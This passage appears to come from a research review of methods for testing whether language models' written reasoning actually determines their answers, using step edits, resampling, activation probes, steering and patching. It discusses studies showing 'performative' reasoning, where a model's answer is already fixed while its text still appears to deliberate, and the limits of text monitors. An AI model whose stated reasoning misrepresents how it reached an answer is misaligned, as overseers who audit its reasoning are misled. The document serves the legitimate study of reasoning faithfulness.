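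Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the original answer, $r$ is the original reasoning and $r^{(i)}$ is the reasoning after an edit to step $i$. If the original answer is "60%" and the model writes it with probability 0.9 after the original reasoning and 0.3 after the edit, the score is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.1. A score of $s$ means that the edit divided the original answer's probability by $e^s$.

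The score depends on what happens to the rest of the trace. Swaroop and colleagues replaced each step with an irrelevant fact and either let the model rewrite the later steps or kept them as they were. They also cut the trace off before the step. The table shows average scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts.

| Model | Test | Step replaced, rest rewritten | Step replaced, rest kept | Trace cut before the step |
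|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.10 | 3.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.43 | 3.47 |
| Mistral 7B | StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Replacing a step in Mistral's maths reasoning typically made the original answer about three times less probable, while cutting the reasoning off at that step made it about fifty times less probable. No edit had much effect on StrategyQA answers.

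This score has a serious limitation for auditing how a model weighs evidence, because it measures how much less likely the model is to repeat "60%", not how far its belief moved. An edit that changes the answer to 61% can score as high as one that changes it to 5%. The score can also fail when the answer is a single word. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a model that decides whether to speak or stay silent. The probability of its decision was close to 1 whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted, so a measure based on that probability was zero for every kind of reasoning.

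### Which sentences matter

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Anchors* that forcing an answer and resampling can identify different sentences as important in the same traces. They chose ten hard maths problems that DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence, they forced an answer 100 times and, separately, let the model finish its reasoning 100 times.

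They measured a sentence's importance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers with and without it. In the pipe example, 90% of verdicts are "leaking" with sentence 3 and 50% are without it, so the divergence is 0.51. When the model wrote nearly the same sentence again, the comparison was uninformative, so they counted only replacements whose meaning differed enough from the original.

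Sentences containing calculations had the largest effect when answers were forced, whereas resampling showed the largest effect for sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt, including decisions to go back and try again. In one example, the problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was initially on track to answer 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits. In sentence 13 it switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal, and continuations from there were much more likely to reach the correct answer, 19. Forcing an answer immediately after sentence 13 did not reveal this effect, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

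In a trace about evidence, the corresponding sentence might be "I'll treat the three cues as independent." Forcing the model to answer right after this sentence would probably not show a changed answer, even though the sentence determines that the log entry will double the odds. The multiplication could look unimportant under resampling, because the model will do it anyway after making that decision. An auditor looking for double counting should therefore resample the sentences that choose a method as well as those that contain numbers.

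Resampling avoids inserting text that the model would never write, but it doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't fully account for the possibility that several routes lead to the same answer. Their main results also come from only 20 traces, all about mathematics.

### Answers at intermediate points

In a 2025 forum post, Sosis used similar methods to test whether models update a belief about the final answer as they reason. Sosis tested five Qwen1.5 models on arithmetic questions with three options. The models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning. None got more than half of the questions right without written reasoning, but all except the smallest scored above 75% with it.

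Sosis took a trace for each question, sampled ten new continuations from the end of each sentence and also forced an answer there. On questions that the original trace got right, almost all the new continuations were also right, wherever they started, except in the smallest model. The forced answers, however, were barely more accurate 60% to 80% of the way through the reasoning than at the start. They became reliable only near the end, where the text usually stated the result. Probes on the activations did little better than chance until the model had calculated the answer. Sosis concluded that there was little evidence that these models anticipate their answers or update beliefs about them.

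This null result doesn't transfer easily to evidence weighing. After the model writes "50 + 10 = 60" as the first step of a longer calculation, it has no partial evidence for one option over another, so even a model that depends completely on its written steps would produce this pattern. In the pipe problem, by contrast, each cue has a correct intermediate probability, so forced answers that didn't change from cue to cue would be a more meaningful failure.

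Intermediate answers can also change when the model's belief has not. The smaller models strongly preferred certain option letters, and the preferred letter sometimes depended on how many sentences they had written. A researcher could mistake such a shift for a change in the model's belief. In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) used logic problems to try to separate the parts of a trace that influence the answer from those that only make it sound plausible. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a forum post on probing such beliefs, describes their approach as active intervention.

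Lanham and colleagues found that a shortened trace gives the same answer as the full one much more often on some tests than on others. The models that Sosis tested could guess the final answer from part of the trace more consistently on common-sense questions, where reasoning barely improved accuracy.

### Difficulty and repaired errors

Jia and Mu studied this dependence on the task more systematically. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In maths problems, they changed a number or an operator. In multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and a set of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), they inserted false claims, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer, with its accuracy on unedited questions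 in brackets.

| Model | School maths | Exam questions | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on tasks that were harder for them. Within the exam questions alone, Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts". The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason, followed errors much less often, even on tasks where its accuracy was low.

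The kinds of edit differed between tasks, so Jia and Mu also tested changed numbers and false claims on both easy and hard arithmetic. Changed numbers misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on school maths and 64.5% on a harder test of multistep arithmetic. For false claims, the rates were 6.5% and 18.6%. Using a statistical model of all the results, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of edit. But the kind of edit can matter more in a particular task than those percentages suggest. On multistep arithmetic, the rate was 46 percentage points higher for changed numbers than for false claims. The size of the numerical error mattered much less, as adding 1 to a number misled the model about as often as doubling it.

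Unchanged answers are hard to interpret because the model may have corrected the error rather than ignored it. Jia and Mu had another model judge whether Gemma had silently ignored an error or explicitly corrected it. Among the cases where the error didn't spread, the share classified as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded the judge's instructions. Even a reliable classification couldn't rule out that the model had corrected errors without saying so.

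The wrong answers are easier to count, but the automatic labels still contained mistakes. Two people checked a sample of 500 continuations. In the randomly chosen part of the sample, they judged that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Most of the difference arose because the software marked correct answers as wrong. The human reviewers' rates were 15% for exam questions and 0% for school maths, so the trend remains but is weaker than in the table.

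Jia and Mu acknowledge that models never write some of these false claims on their own. They found that words from the inserted text reappeared more often in continuations that went wrong, which suggests that the models used the content and weren't merely confused by it.

These results suggest that an easy calculation is a poor choice for the pipe problem. A model can redo the multiplication of four numbers from the prompt, so an unchanged answer after an edit would be little evidence of how it treats longer problems. Jia and Mu tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters. If the pattern holds for larger models, a strong current model may need its written reasoning only for problems with many cues or with cues that depend on each other in complicated ways.

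### Early steps and late steps

Jia and Mu found that early errors spread more often than late ones. Gemma gave a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases when they edited a step a quarter of the way through the trace, 27.4% halfway through and 22.5% at three-quarters. One reason is that an early error has more steps left to spread through.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found the greatest effect later in the trace. They also changed one step and deleted everything after it, but then read the model's answer at once instead of letting it continue. They compared the correct answer's lead over its closest rival, measured in logits, with its lead after the full original trace:

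$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{original lead} - \text{lead after edit}}{|\text{original lead}|} \times 100$$

A loss of 100 means that the lead disappears, and a negative loss means that it grows. On school maths, the average loss was about 96 for both Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, and 61.5 for Gemma 2 9B. On a logic test with invented words, all three models were 99% to 100% accurate, but their losses were 20.6 for Llama, 84.3 for DeepSeek and −52.5 for Gemma. High accuracy therefore did not indicate how much a model depended on its written reasoning.

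Ye and colleagues conclude that influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a trace, and that developers could in principle cut the steps after that. Their results support this only loosely, because just three of the nine peaks fall in that range. The peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8 in the maths problems and at steps 9 to 11 of 12 in a bracket-matching task. In the logic test, it came at step 11 of 16 or, for Llama and DeepSeek, at the last step.

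The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they measure influence at different times. In one, the model continues writing after the edit, so it can repair an early error or carry it into many later steps. In the other, the model has to answer immediately, so the edited step is the last reasoning it reads. An auditor who reports that "late steps matter most" should say which of these experiments the claim comes from.

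Cutting the trace also makes Ye and colleagues' scores harder to interpret. They note that a low loss at one step could mean that the model doesn't rely on that step, or that the earlier steps were already enough. Gemma's negative score is also ambiguous. Ye and colleagues believe the reasoning interfered with an answer the model already had, but removing the later text could have raised the model's confidence even without the false step. Comparing the edited trace with an unedited one cut at the same point would isolate the effect of the error.

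### When breaking the format changes the answer

Any edit disturbs the format of the reasoning as well as its content, and Mendi and Bent measured how much this matters. They had Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak. In cases where silence was correct, the model chose to speak 98.9% of the time with reasoning switched off and 23.2% of the time with it on.

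Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions. Replacing reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, which is what the model does when it doesn't reason. Much of the effect of an edit can therefore come from returning the model to its default behaviour, regardless of what the deleted text contained, so the first result alone is not strong evidence that the model was using the missing half.

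Mendi and Bent attribute the 12.6-point difference to the reasoning's content. Whether they are right depends on what the filler replaced, which the paper describes in two different ways. If the filler replaced all of the reasoning, the difference shows that keeping the first half helps preserve the decision. If it replaced only the second half, both versions contain the same first half, and the difference shows only that replacing the second half with filler is more disruptive than cutting that half.

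In the pipe problem, the default might be the 20% prior or a guess of 50%. A model that fell back on either after a clumsy edit would appear to depend heavily on the deleted sentence. An auditor can check for this by comparing the new answer with the expected one. Deleting the log entry should move the answer to 43%, so an answer of 20% suggests that the edit disrupted the model's reasoning rather than just removing the entry's ratio of 2.

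### Training models to depend on their steps

Swaroop and colleagues used their score to train models as well as to test them. For each step in a trace, they inserted an irrelevant fact from the same field, rewritten in the model's style, and let the model continue. They kept the traces with scores between 0.5 and 8. Lower scores usually meant that the model had ignored or corrected the inserted fact, and higher scores usually meant that the text was incoherent. They then trained the model on the text that followed the insertion, and added the correct answer to the higher-scoring traces to protect accuracy. The comparison below is between these models and versions of the same models trained only on final answers.

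| Model | Test | Score, answers only | Score, LIFT | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.71 | 50% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.58 | 1.33 | 90% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 0.59 | 1.12 | 90% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.72 | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.45 | 87% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.58 | 87% | 86% |

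The scores rose in every case. The largest relative gains were on StrategyQA, where the scores started very low. Before training, replacing a step had almost no effect on the probability of Mistral's original answer, but after training it about halved that probability. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, though Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 9 points, which is more than the stated margins of error can explain.

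A higher score isn't clearly an improvement, because the training data leave out most cases in which a model recovered from the irrelevant fact, so LIFT may make models easier to mislead. The scores for cutting a trace, which inserts no false text, also rose (from 3.95 to 5.32 for Mistral on GSM8K). This suggests that the models came to depend more on the reasoning being present, but neither score subtracts the effect of disrupting the format.

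Mendi and Bent tried a related idea and got no benefit. They gave Qwen3-8B an extra reward during reinforcement learning when cutting its reasoning short would have changed a correct decision. The difference between the cut and the filler fell from 12.6 points before training to 6.3, 8.0 and 11.0 points in three training runs. They suspect the model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of a reasoning passage, whatever it contained.

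A model whose answers depend more on its written reasoning can also be less accurate. If someone inserts a false ratio into the reasoning, a model that detects the mismatch with the prompt gives a better answer than one that uses the ratio, but an auditor can trust the second model's reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer.

### Editing the weight of a cue

The researchers altered sums, operators, logical rules and factual claims, or removed text, but none of the edits described here changed a likelihood or the weight of a cue. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' coin experiments, in which answers followed miscounted totals, but Li and colleagues did not insert those mistakes.

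A direct test would work best if the weight appeared only in the model's own text. The prompt could describe the pressure drop without giving a ratio, so that the model has to supply one, for example by writing that such a drop is about six times as common with a leak. Changing the 6 then creates no conflict with the prompt that the model ought to repair. The researcher would also have to change the running odds in that sentence, delete everything after it and let the model continue. With the other ratios at 2 and 0.5, the predictions are:

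| Ratio written for the gauge | Final odds | Answer if the model follows the text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 12 | 3 | 75% |
| 24 | 6 | 86% |

Testing several ratios instead of one shows how closely the answer follows the text. For each written ratio, the researcher would average the log-odds of the answers over many continuations, then fit a line to these averages against the logarithm of the ratio. A slope of 1 means the model gives the ratio its full weight, and a slope of 0 means it ignores the number. With a slope of 0.5, doubling the ratio from 6 to 12 would raise an answer of 60% to only 68%.

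The test would need two comparisons to rule out disruption from the edit itself. Rewording the sentence while keeping the 6 should leave the answer at 60%, and so should changing a number unrelated to the leak, such as the date of the log entry. Resampling can avoid the unnatural text that editing may produce. If the model generates the gauge sentence many times from the same starting point, it will sometimes write 4 or 10 without any editing, and the researcher can check whether the final answers change accordingly. Resampling tests only the ratios that the model tends to write, and other wording in the sentence may vary with them.

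Longer traces often repeat a number when the model checks its work, so the researcher would have to edit the copies separately and together. If changing either copy alone leaves the answer at 60% but changing both moves it to 75%, each copy was hiding the effect of changing the other. The same method could test for double counting, since replacing "the log is a separate reading" with "the clerk copied the gauge" should lower the answer from 60% to 43%.

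## Reading and changing internal activations

A model could reach its answer of 60% for the pipe before it writes anything, then write a calculation that leads to that number. Editing the written reasoning often can't show whether this happened. Researchers with access to the model's activations can also train a probe to look for the answer before the text states it, and they can change the activations to see whether the answer changes.

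### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to predict, partway through the reasoning, whether a model will call a pipe "leaking" or "sound". The researcher runs the model on several hundred pipes, saves the activations at one layer and one token, and labels each set with the verdict the model eventually gave. The activations form a list of several thousand numbers, $h$. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

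$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that best fit the labels. The researcher then tests the probe on new pipes. Other sentences from the training traces would be too easy a test, because activations from one trace resemble each other and the probe could score well by identifying the trace.

A linear probe of this kind reads one token at a time, so it fails if the relevant information is at different tokens in different traces. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, combines the activations of all the tokens so far, and classifies the result.

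Either kind of probe can succeed by using information that is already in the text. If the trace contains "the odds are now 1.5", a probe that recovers 60% has found only what a reader could calculate. Even before the reasoning starts, a probe can use the words "pressure drop" in the prompt to predict "leaking" better than chance. A probe therefore needs a control that predicts the same label from the text alone, and only the probe's advantage over that control is evidence of something the text doesn't show.

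Probes that read a model's activations can have only a small advantage over classifiers that read its text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe to predict whether a maths trace would end in a correct answer. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct trace above a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 0.81 in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Both differences were below 0.05, the minimum advantage the team had decided in advance to count as evidence that a probe used information in the activations.

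### An answer the text has not yet given

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of the MMLU exam set and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

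- An attention probe, trained on MMLU traces cut off at random points, estimates the probability of each option from the activations.
- Forced answering cuts the trace off and converts the model's scores for the four option letters into probabilities.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the unfinished trace and names the option the model seems to be heading for. Its instructions forbid it to solve the question and tell it to answer "N/A" if the text shows no clear preference.

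Averaged over all points in R1's MMLU traces, the attention probe predicted the final answer 88.0% of the time. A linear probe did so 31.9% of the time, slightly above the chance rate of about 28%. Boppana and colleagues infer that R1 doesn't keep its current answer available at every token. The attention probes were not trained on GPQA, but their accuracy on it was 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS.

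On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor couldn't name the answer until later. On GPQA, all three started much lower and improved gradually. The researchers quantified this contrast by comparing how fast the methods gained accuracy over the trace, where a value near zero means they gained at about the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answers against monitor |
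|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern performative because the model keeps writing as though it were still deciding. On a question about what "New World Order" meant, for example, the probe gave option B a probability above 90% from the start, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

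The difference between easy and hard questions is large for R1 but smaller for GPT-OSS, whose value on GPQA is still about half its value on MMLU. The measure compares rates of improvement, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero.

The monitor's instructions also forbid it from solving the questions. R1 probably gets most easy exam questions right, so a capable reader could predict its answers by solving them. The gap therefore shows only that the text doesn't state a choice, not that the activations contain something a reader couldn't infer from the question. A monitor allowed to solve the question would be a fairer text-only control. The researchers trained a probe on random labels, which scored 28.2%, and they take this as a sign that their real probe isn't computing the answers itself. But a probe trained on random labels would fail on new questions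 however powerful it was, because those labels carry no information about the answers.

Smaller models depended more on their reasoning. The researchers trained probes on four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that had learned from R1's output. The probes' average accuracy on MMLU ranged from 55% for the smallest model to 73% for the largest. The final answer generally became predictable later in these models than in R1. Reasoning that is unnecessary for a large model can therefore be necessary for a small one on the same question.

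### Moments of reconsideration

Phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider" would be misleading if the model's answer were already fixed. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark corrections of earlier reasoning, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in each trace. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, which made up 215 of R1's 522 traces on MMLU.

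These confident traces contained 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. These rates differ by only about a factor of two, so the researchers overstate the result when they write that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe shows large shifts. Difficult questions may also cause both lower confidence and more reconsideration, so a particular "wait" may not mark a change in belief.

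The timing results are mixed. The researchers looked for turning points within ten steps of a change of at least 20% in the probe's top probability. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift as at other times on MMLU, but not on GPQA. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, a reconsideration followed in 59% of windows that began with a shift and 35% of other windows, while on GPQA reconsiderations were more common in windows without a shift. The results changed substantially with the window length and shift size, and the researchers conclude that no simple pattern exists. An auditor can't yet use a written change of mind to tell when an internal one happened.

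### Predictable answers and settled beliefs

A probe trained on final answers predicts the model's final answer. If a model nearly always calls a pipe with a pressure drop "leaking", a probe could detect the pressure drop and predict that answer before the model had used the log entry or the dry ground. The prediction would be accurate even though the model had not yet combined the evidence.

Even a confident forecast can be wrong about a particular trace. In another of Boppana and colleagues' examples, R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe predicted option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% after the model had gone through the options. At step 38 the reasoning text identified the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched answers. Stopping the reasoning when the probe reached 90% would have produced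 the wrong answer.

Early stopping is still useful despite such reversals. When the researchers stopped R1's reasoning on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, R1 kept 97% of its original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence kept 97% of the accuracy with half the tokens. These accuracy figures are net, so they don't show how many answers the later reasoning would have corrected or made wrong.

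Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the model's answer before it had written any reasoning. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from some premises.

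To build their linear probe, they took the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" for 500 training questions, averaged them separately for the questions the model eventually answered yes and those it answered no, and subtracted one average from the other. They scored each new question by the cosine similarity between its activations and this difference. Using one fixed position helps explain why a linear probe worked here but failed for Boppana and colleagues, who needed it to work at every token.

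For each model and task, Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges cover the five models.

| Task | AUC of the probe | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
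| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The anachronism results show most clearly why an early answer may be an easily changed default rather than a settled belief. The probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly, and the models usually gave the same answer without any reasoning, but wrong reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues describe the models as having limited sensitivity to their reasoning, which fits the ellipsis results much better than the results with wrong reasoning.

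They attribute the weaker probes on logical deduction to models working out those answers as they write. Differences between the models on this task complicate that explanation. Gemma 2 9B gained most from reasoning, going from 65% to 90% accuracy, and had the best probe, at 0.88. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning and had the worst probe, at 0.69. A weak probe may therefore mean that the model has no stable answer when the probe is applied, whether or not its reasoning later produces a good one.

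The study also lacks a text-only control. One question describes a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone, and a classifier trained only on the question's text could learn to flag that. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably detect general concepts, such as "impossible", that happen to determine the answer, rather than a stored statement like "my answer is A".

### Steering towards the opposite answer

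To test whether the models used the information the probes had found, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of each probe's direction to the activations, pushing "yes" answers towards "no" and vice versa. In many settings, this changed more than half of the answers. A model reduced to guessing would also change half of its answers to yes-or-no questions, so this result has to be compared with the effect of random directions. Random directions of the same length pushed the share of changed answers towards 50% as their strength increased. The probe direction always had a larger effect, and its advantage was greatest in the two largest models because random directions disturbed them less.

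This shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. The researchers added the direction at every token the model wrote after the prompt, so it could have affected the answer by changing each reasoning step. Testing for early commitment would require changing the activations only at the colon, then letting the model continue without further intervention.

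Cox and colleagues argue that steering doesn't work only through the written steps, because some steered traces state correct premises and then draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. In one, the model writes that limes are the cheapest fruit, then rejects the statement that limes are the cheapest. GPT-5-mini sorted a random sample of 200 steered traces that ended in wrong answers. It found 40 with correct premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, 47 that argued coherently for the new answer from false premises, and 108 with both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. It gave the same label on a second attempt 81.5% of the time.

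The result did not hold for GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model the team tested. A probe could still predict the model's answers to the anachronism questions before the reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9. But steering along the probe direction had a negligible effect compared with random directions, so the probe was accurate without identifying a direction that controlled the answer. Cox and colleagues suggest that this is because reasoning models depend more on the text they write.

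### Finding the step where reasoning fails

If a trace ends in a wrong answer, an auditor wants to know which sentence caused the error. In the pipe problem, it might be the one that treats the log entry as a separate reading. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes can find such steps in hard maths problems. They first located the steps by brute force, cutting each failed trace at many points, having the model finish it 8 times (sometimes 16) from each point, and counting how many continuations reached the right answer.

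Suppose successive cuts give 5, 4, 0, 2, 0 and 0 successes out of 8. The model could still recover at the fourth cut, so the failing step is the one that ends at the fifth. More generally, the failing step is the first one at which the success rate drops to 10% or less and stays there. Some failed traces have no failing step, because the model had almost no chance from the start or could still have succeeded at the end.

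The probe trained on final answers did worst on traces with a failing step, meaning an irreversible mistake. In Qwen3-8B, it gave 81% of these traces at least a 50% probability of being correct, compared with 47% of the traces that could still have succeeded at the end. A second probe, trained on the success rates using the same activations, tended to rank the two groups in the opposite order. When one trace from each group was compared, the first probe gave the trace with a failing step the higher score in 76% of pairs, and the second did so in 40%. The probes' training differed in several ways, so the labels alone may not explain the reversal. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to treat a probe's output as the model's own assessment of its reasoning.

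Locating the failing step was even harder. The median failing step came 70% of the way through the trace in the 4B model and 75% in the 8B model. The researchers therefore compared each probe with a rule that always picks the same relative position. A probe trained to find the failing step in Qwen3-4B did not beat this rule in any of ten runs, when a guess within two steps counted as correct. Averaging the predictions of five such probes did beat it under one of two training settings, which hints at some information beyond the length of the trace. The only type of probe tested for this in the 8B model did worse than the rule.

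The activations may still contain the failing step's location. The researchers' labels are noisy because they used only 8 or 16 continuations per cut, and for about half of the traces, the activations they stored for the final step came from an earlier one. But for now, an auditor who wants to find a failing step would do better to resample the reasoning than to rely on these probes, even though resampling takes far more compute.

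### Patching with a predicted result

Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. In the pipe problem, a researcher could run the model once with a gauge ratio of 6 and once with a ratio of 12. They could then copy the activations from where the second run writes "12" to where the first run writes "6", leaving the first run's text unchanged. If the model uses the sentence stating the ratio, its answer should rise from 60% to 75%.

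Getting the predicted answer of 75% is stronger evidence than getting just any wrong answer. A patch could cause a wrong answer by disrupting the calculation, even if the sentence's content didn't matter. It is unlikely to produce 75% by accident, because the rest of the calculation has to use the new ratio to reach that number.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses this kind of prediction on chains of invented facts. A prompt states facts such as "the r of X is Y" about made-up words, and the model has to follow two to six links, writing down the result of each. For every step, the researchers made a second version in which one changed fact leads to a different word, and the prompt contains the facts needed to continue from that word. A patch succeeds only if it produces the final word that follows from the changed step.

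In Qwen3-4B, patching a stated step at layer 8 produced the predicted word in 76.9% of 851 attempts. Inserting the same activations at a random position did so in 11.3%. Patching the original fact in the prompt, which the researchers treat as an upper limit, succeeded in 83%. As expected, patches made after the model had answered never changed the answer. By layer 20 of 36, patching the step no longer worked, presumably because information from the step had already reached the later text at lower layers.

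The researchers then ran the usual text test on the same items, replacing the written word with the alternative and letting the model continue. This produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. On matched items, 111 answers changed only under the text edit and 14 changed only under the patch, a difference of 11.4 percentage points. The gap was 20.2 points for two-link chains and 6.6 points for six-link chains.

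Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how far the model's answer depends on its stated steps, and that results from text edits should be treated as upper limits. The patching result could equally be a lower limit, because the patch replaces the activations at only one layer and later tokens can still pick up the original word from the layers below. A text edit replaces the word at every layer, but it also shows the model a contradiction, which may change how the model continues. The share of steps that the model uses could lie anywhere between the two figures. Both methods indicate that Qwen3-4B usually works from the steps it has written in this task.

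The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did so less often, with a patching rate of 54.8% overall. Its rate fell from 68.4% for two links to 29.7% for six, whereas the 4B model stayed between 75% and 79%. In Jia and Mu's experiments, however, models followed changed text more often on hard tasks, so greater difficulty doesn't consistently make a model rely more or less on its reasoning. Looking up a word is also much simpler than weighing a cue, since each step has one right result and nothing has to be added up.

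### Moving reasoning into a direct answer

Another kind of patch tests whether the activations of a reasoning trace contain enough information to solve the problem. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B school maths problems in two forms, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one for just the answer. They took the activations of one reasoning token and inserted them at the last token of the answer-only prompt. They repeated this for every reasoning token and about half of the layers.

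| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | At least one patch gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8% | 89.2% | 99.7% |

The last column includes nearly all the problems on which the model's own reasoning had failed, and the researchers take this as evidence that the solution was present but unused. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a 180-token trace tested at 16 layers gives 2,880 attempts per problem. If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed on 99.7% of problems. When the researchers replaced the activations behind successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% of those patches still gave the right answer. This control supports the claim that content matters to a typical patch, but not that a single success among thousands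 of attempts reveals a hidden solution.

In Llama, the average success rate of patches ranged from 18% to 33%, depending on the layer. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often than those from the last quarter (34% against 22%), and patches from verbs worked more often than those from the results of calculations (42% against 19%). Many successful patches may have restarted the step-by-step reasoning that the prompt had told the model to skip. After a patch, the model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but 10.8% of the time when it wrote only an answer. The higher success rate of early patches also fits this explanation, because if patches delivered a finished answer, those from near the end of the reasoning should work best.

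A follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks. The researchers labelled each token's activations as "recovering" if patching them produced the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. Linear probes could tell the two apart on new questions, with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. The researchers then computed a direction for each question from the average of its recovering activations, $c^+$, and the average of its failed ones, $c^-$:

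$$d \propto c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$$

Turning the last activations of the direct prompt to point along this direction raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%. Llama reached 69% by reasoning, which took ten times as much text. The same change raised Qwen's accuracy from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% for reasoning.

These gains depend on the researchers knowing the correct answers. They decide which activations are recovering by comparing the model's output with the answer key, so the direction for a yes-or-no question may mostly push the model towards the correct word. The same procedure might produce a direction that leads to the wrong answer just as reliably if that were the target. Pushing the activations towards the failed average cut Llama's accuracy to 9%, well below its accuracy when answering directly. Open-ended maths is a partial exception, because the answer is hard to guess and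 the model wrote out short calculations before giving it.

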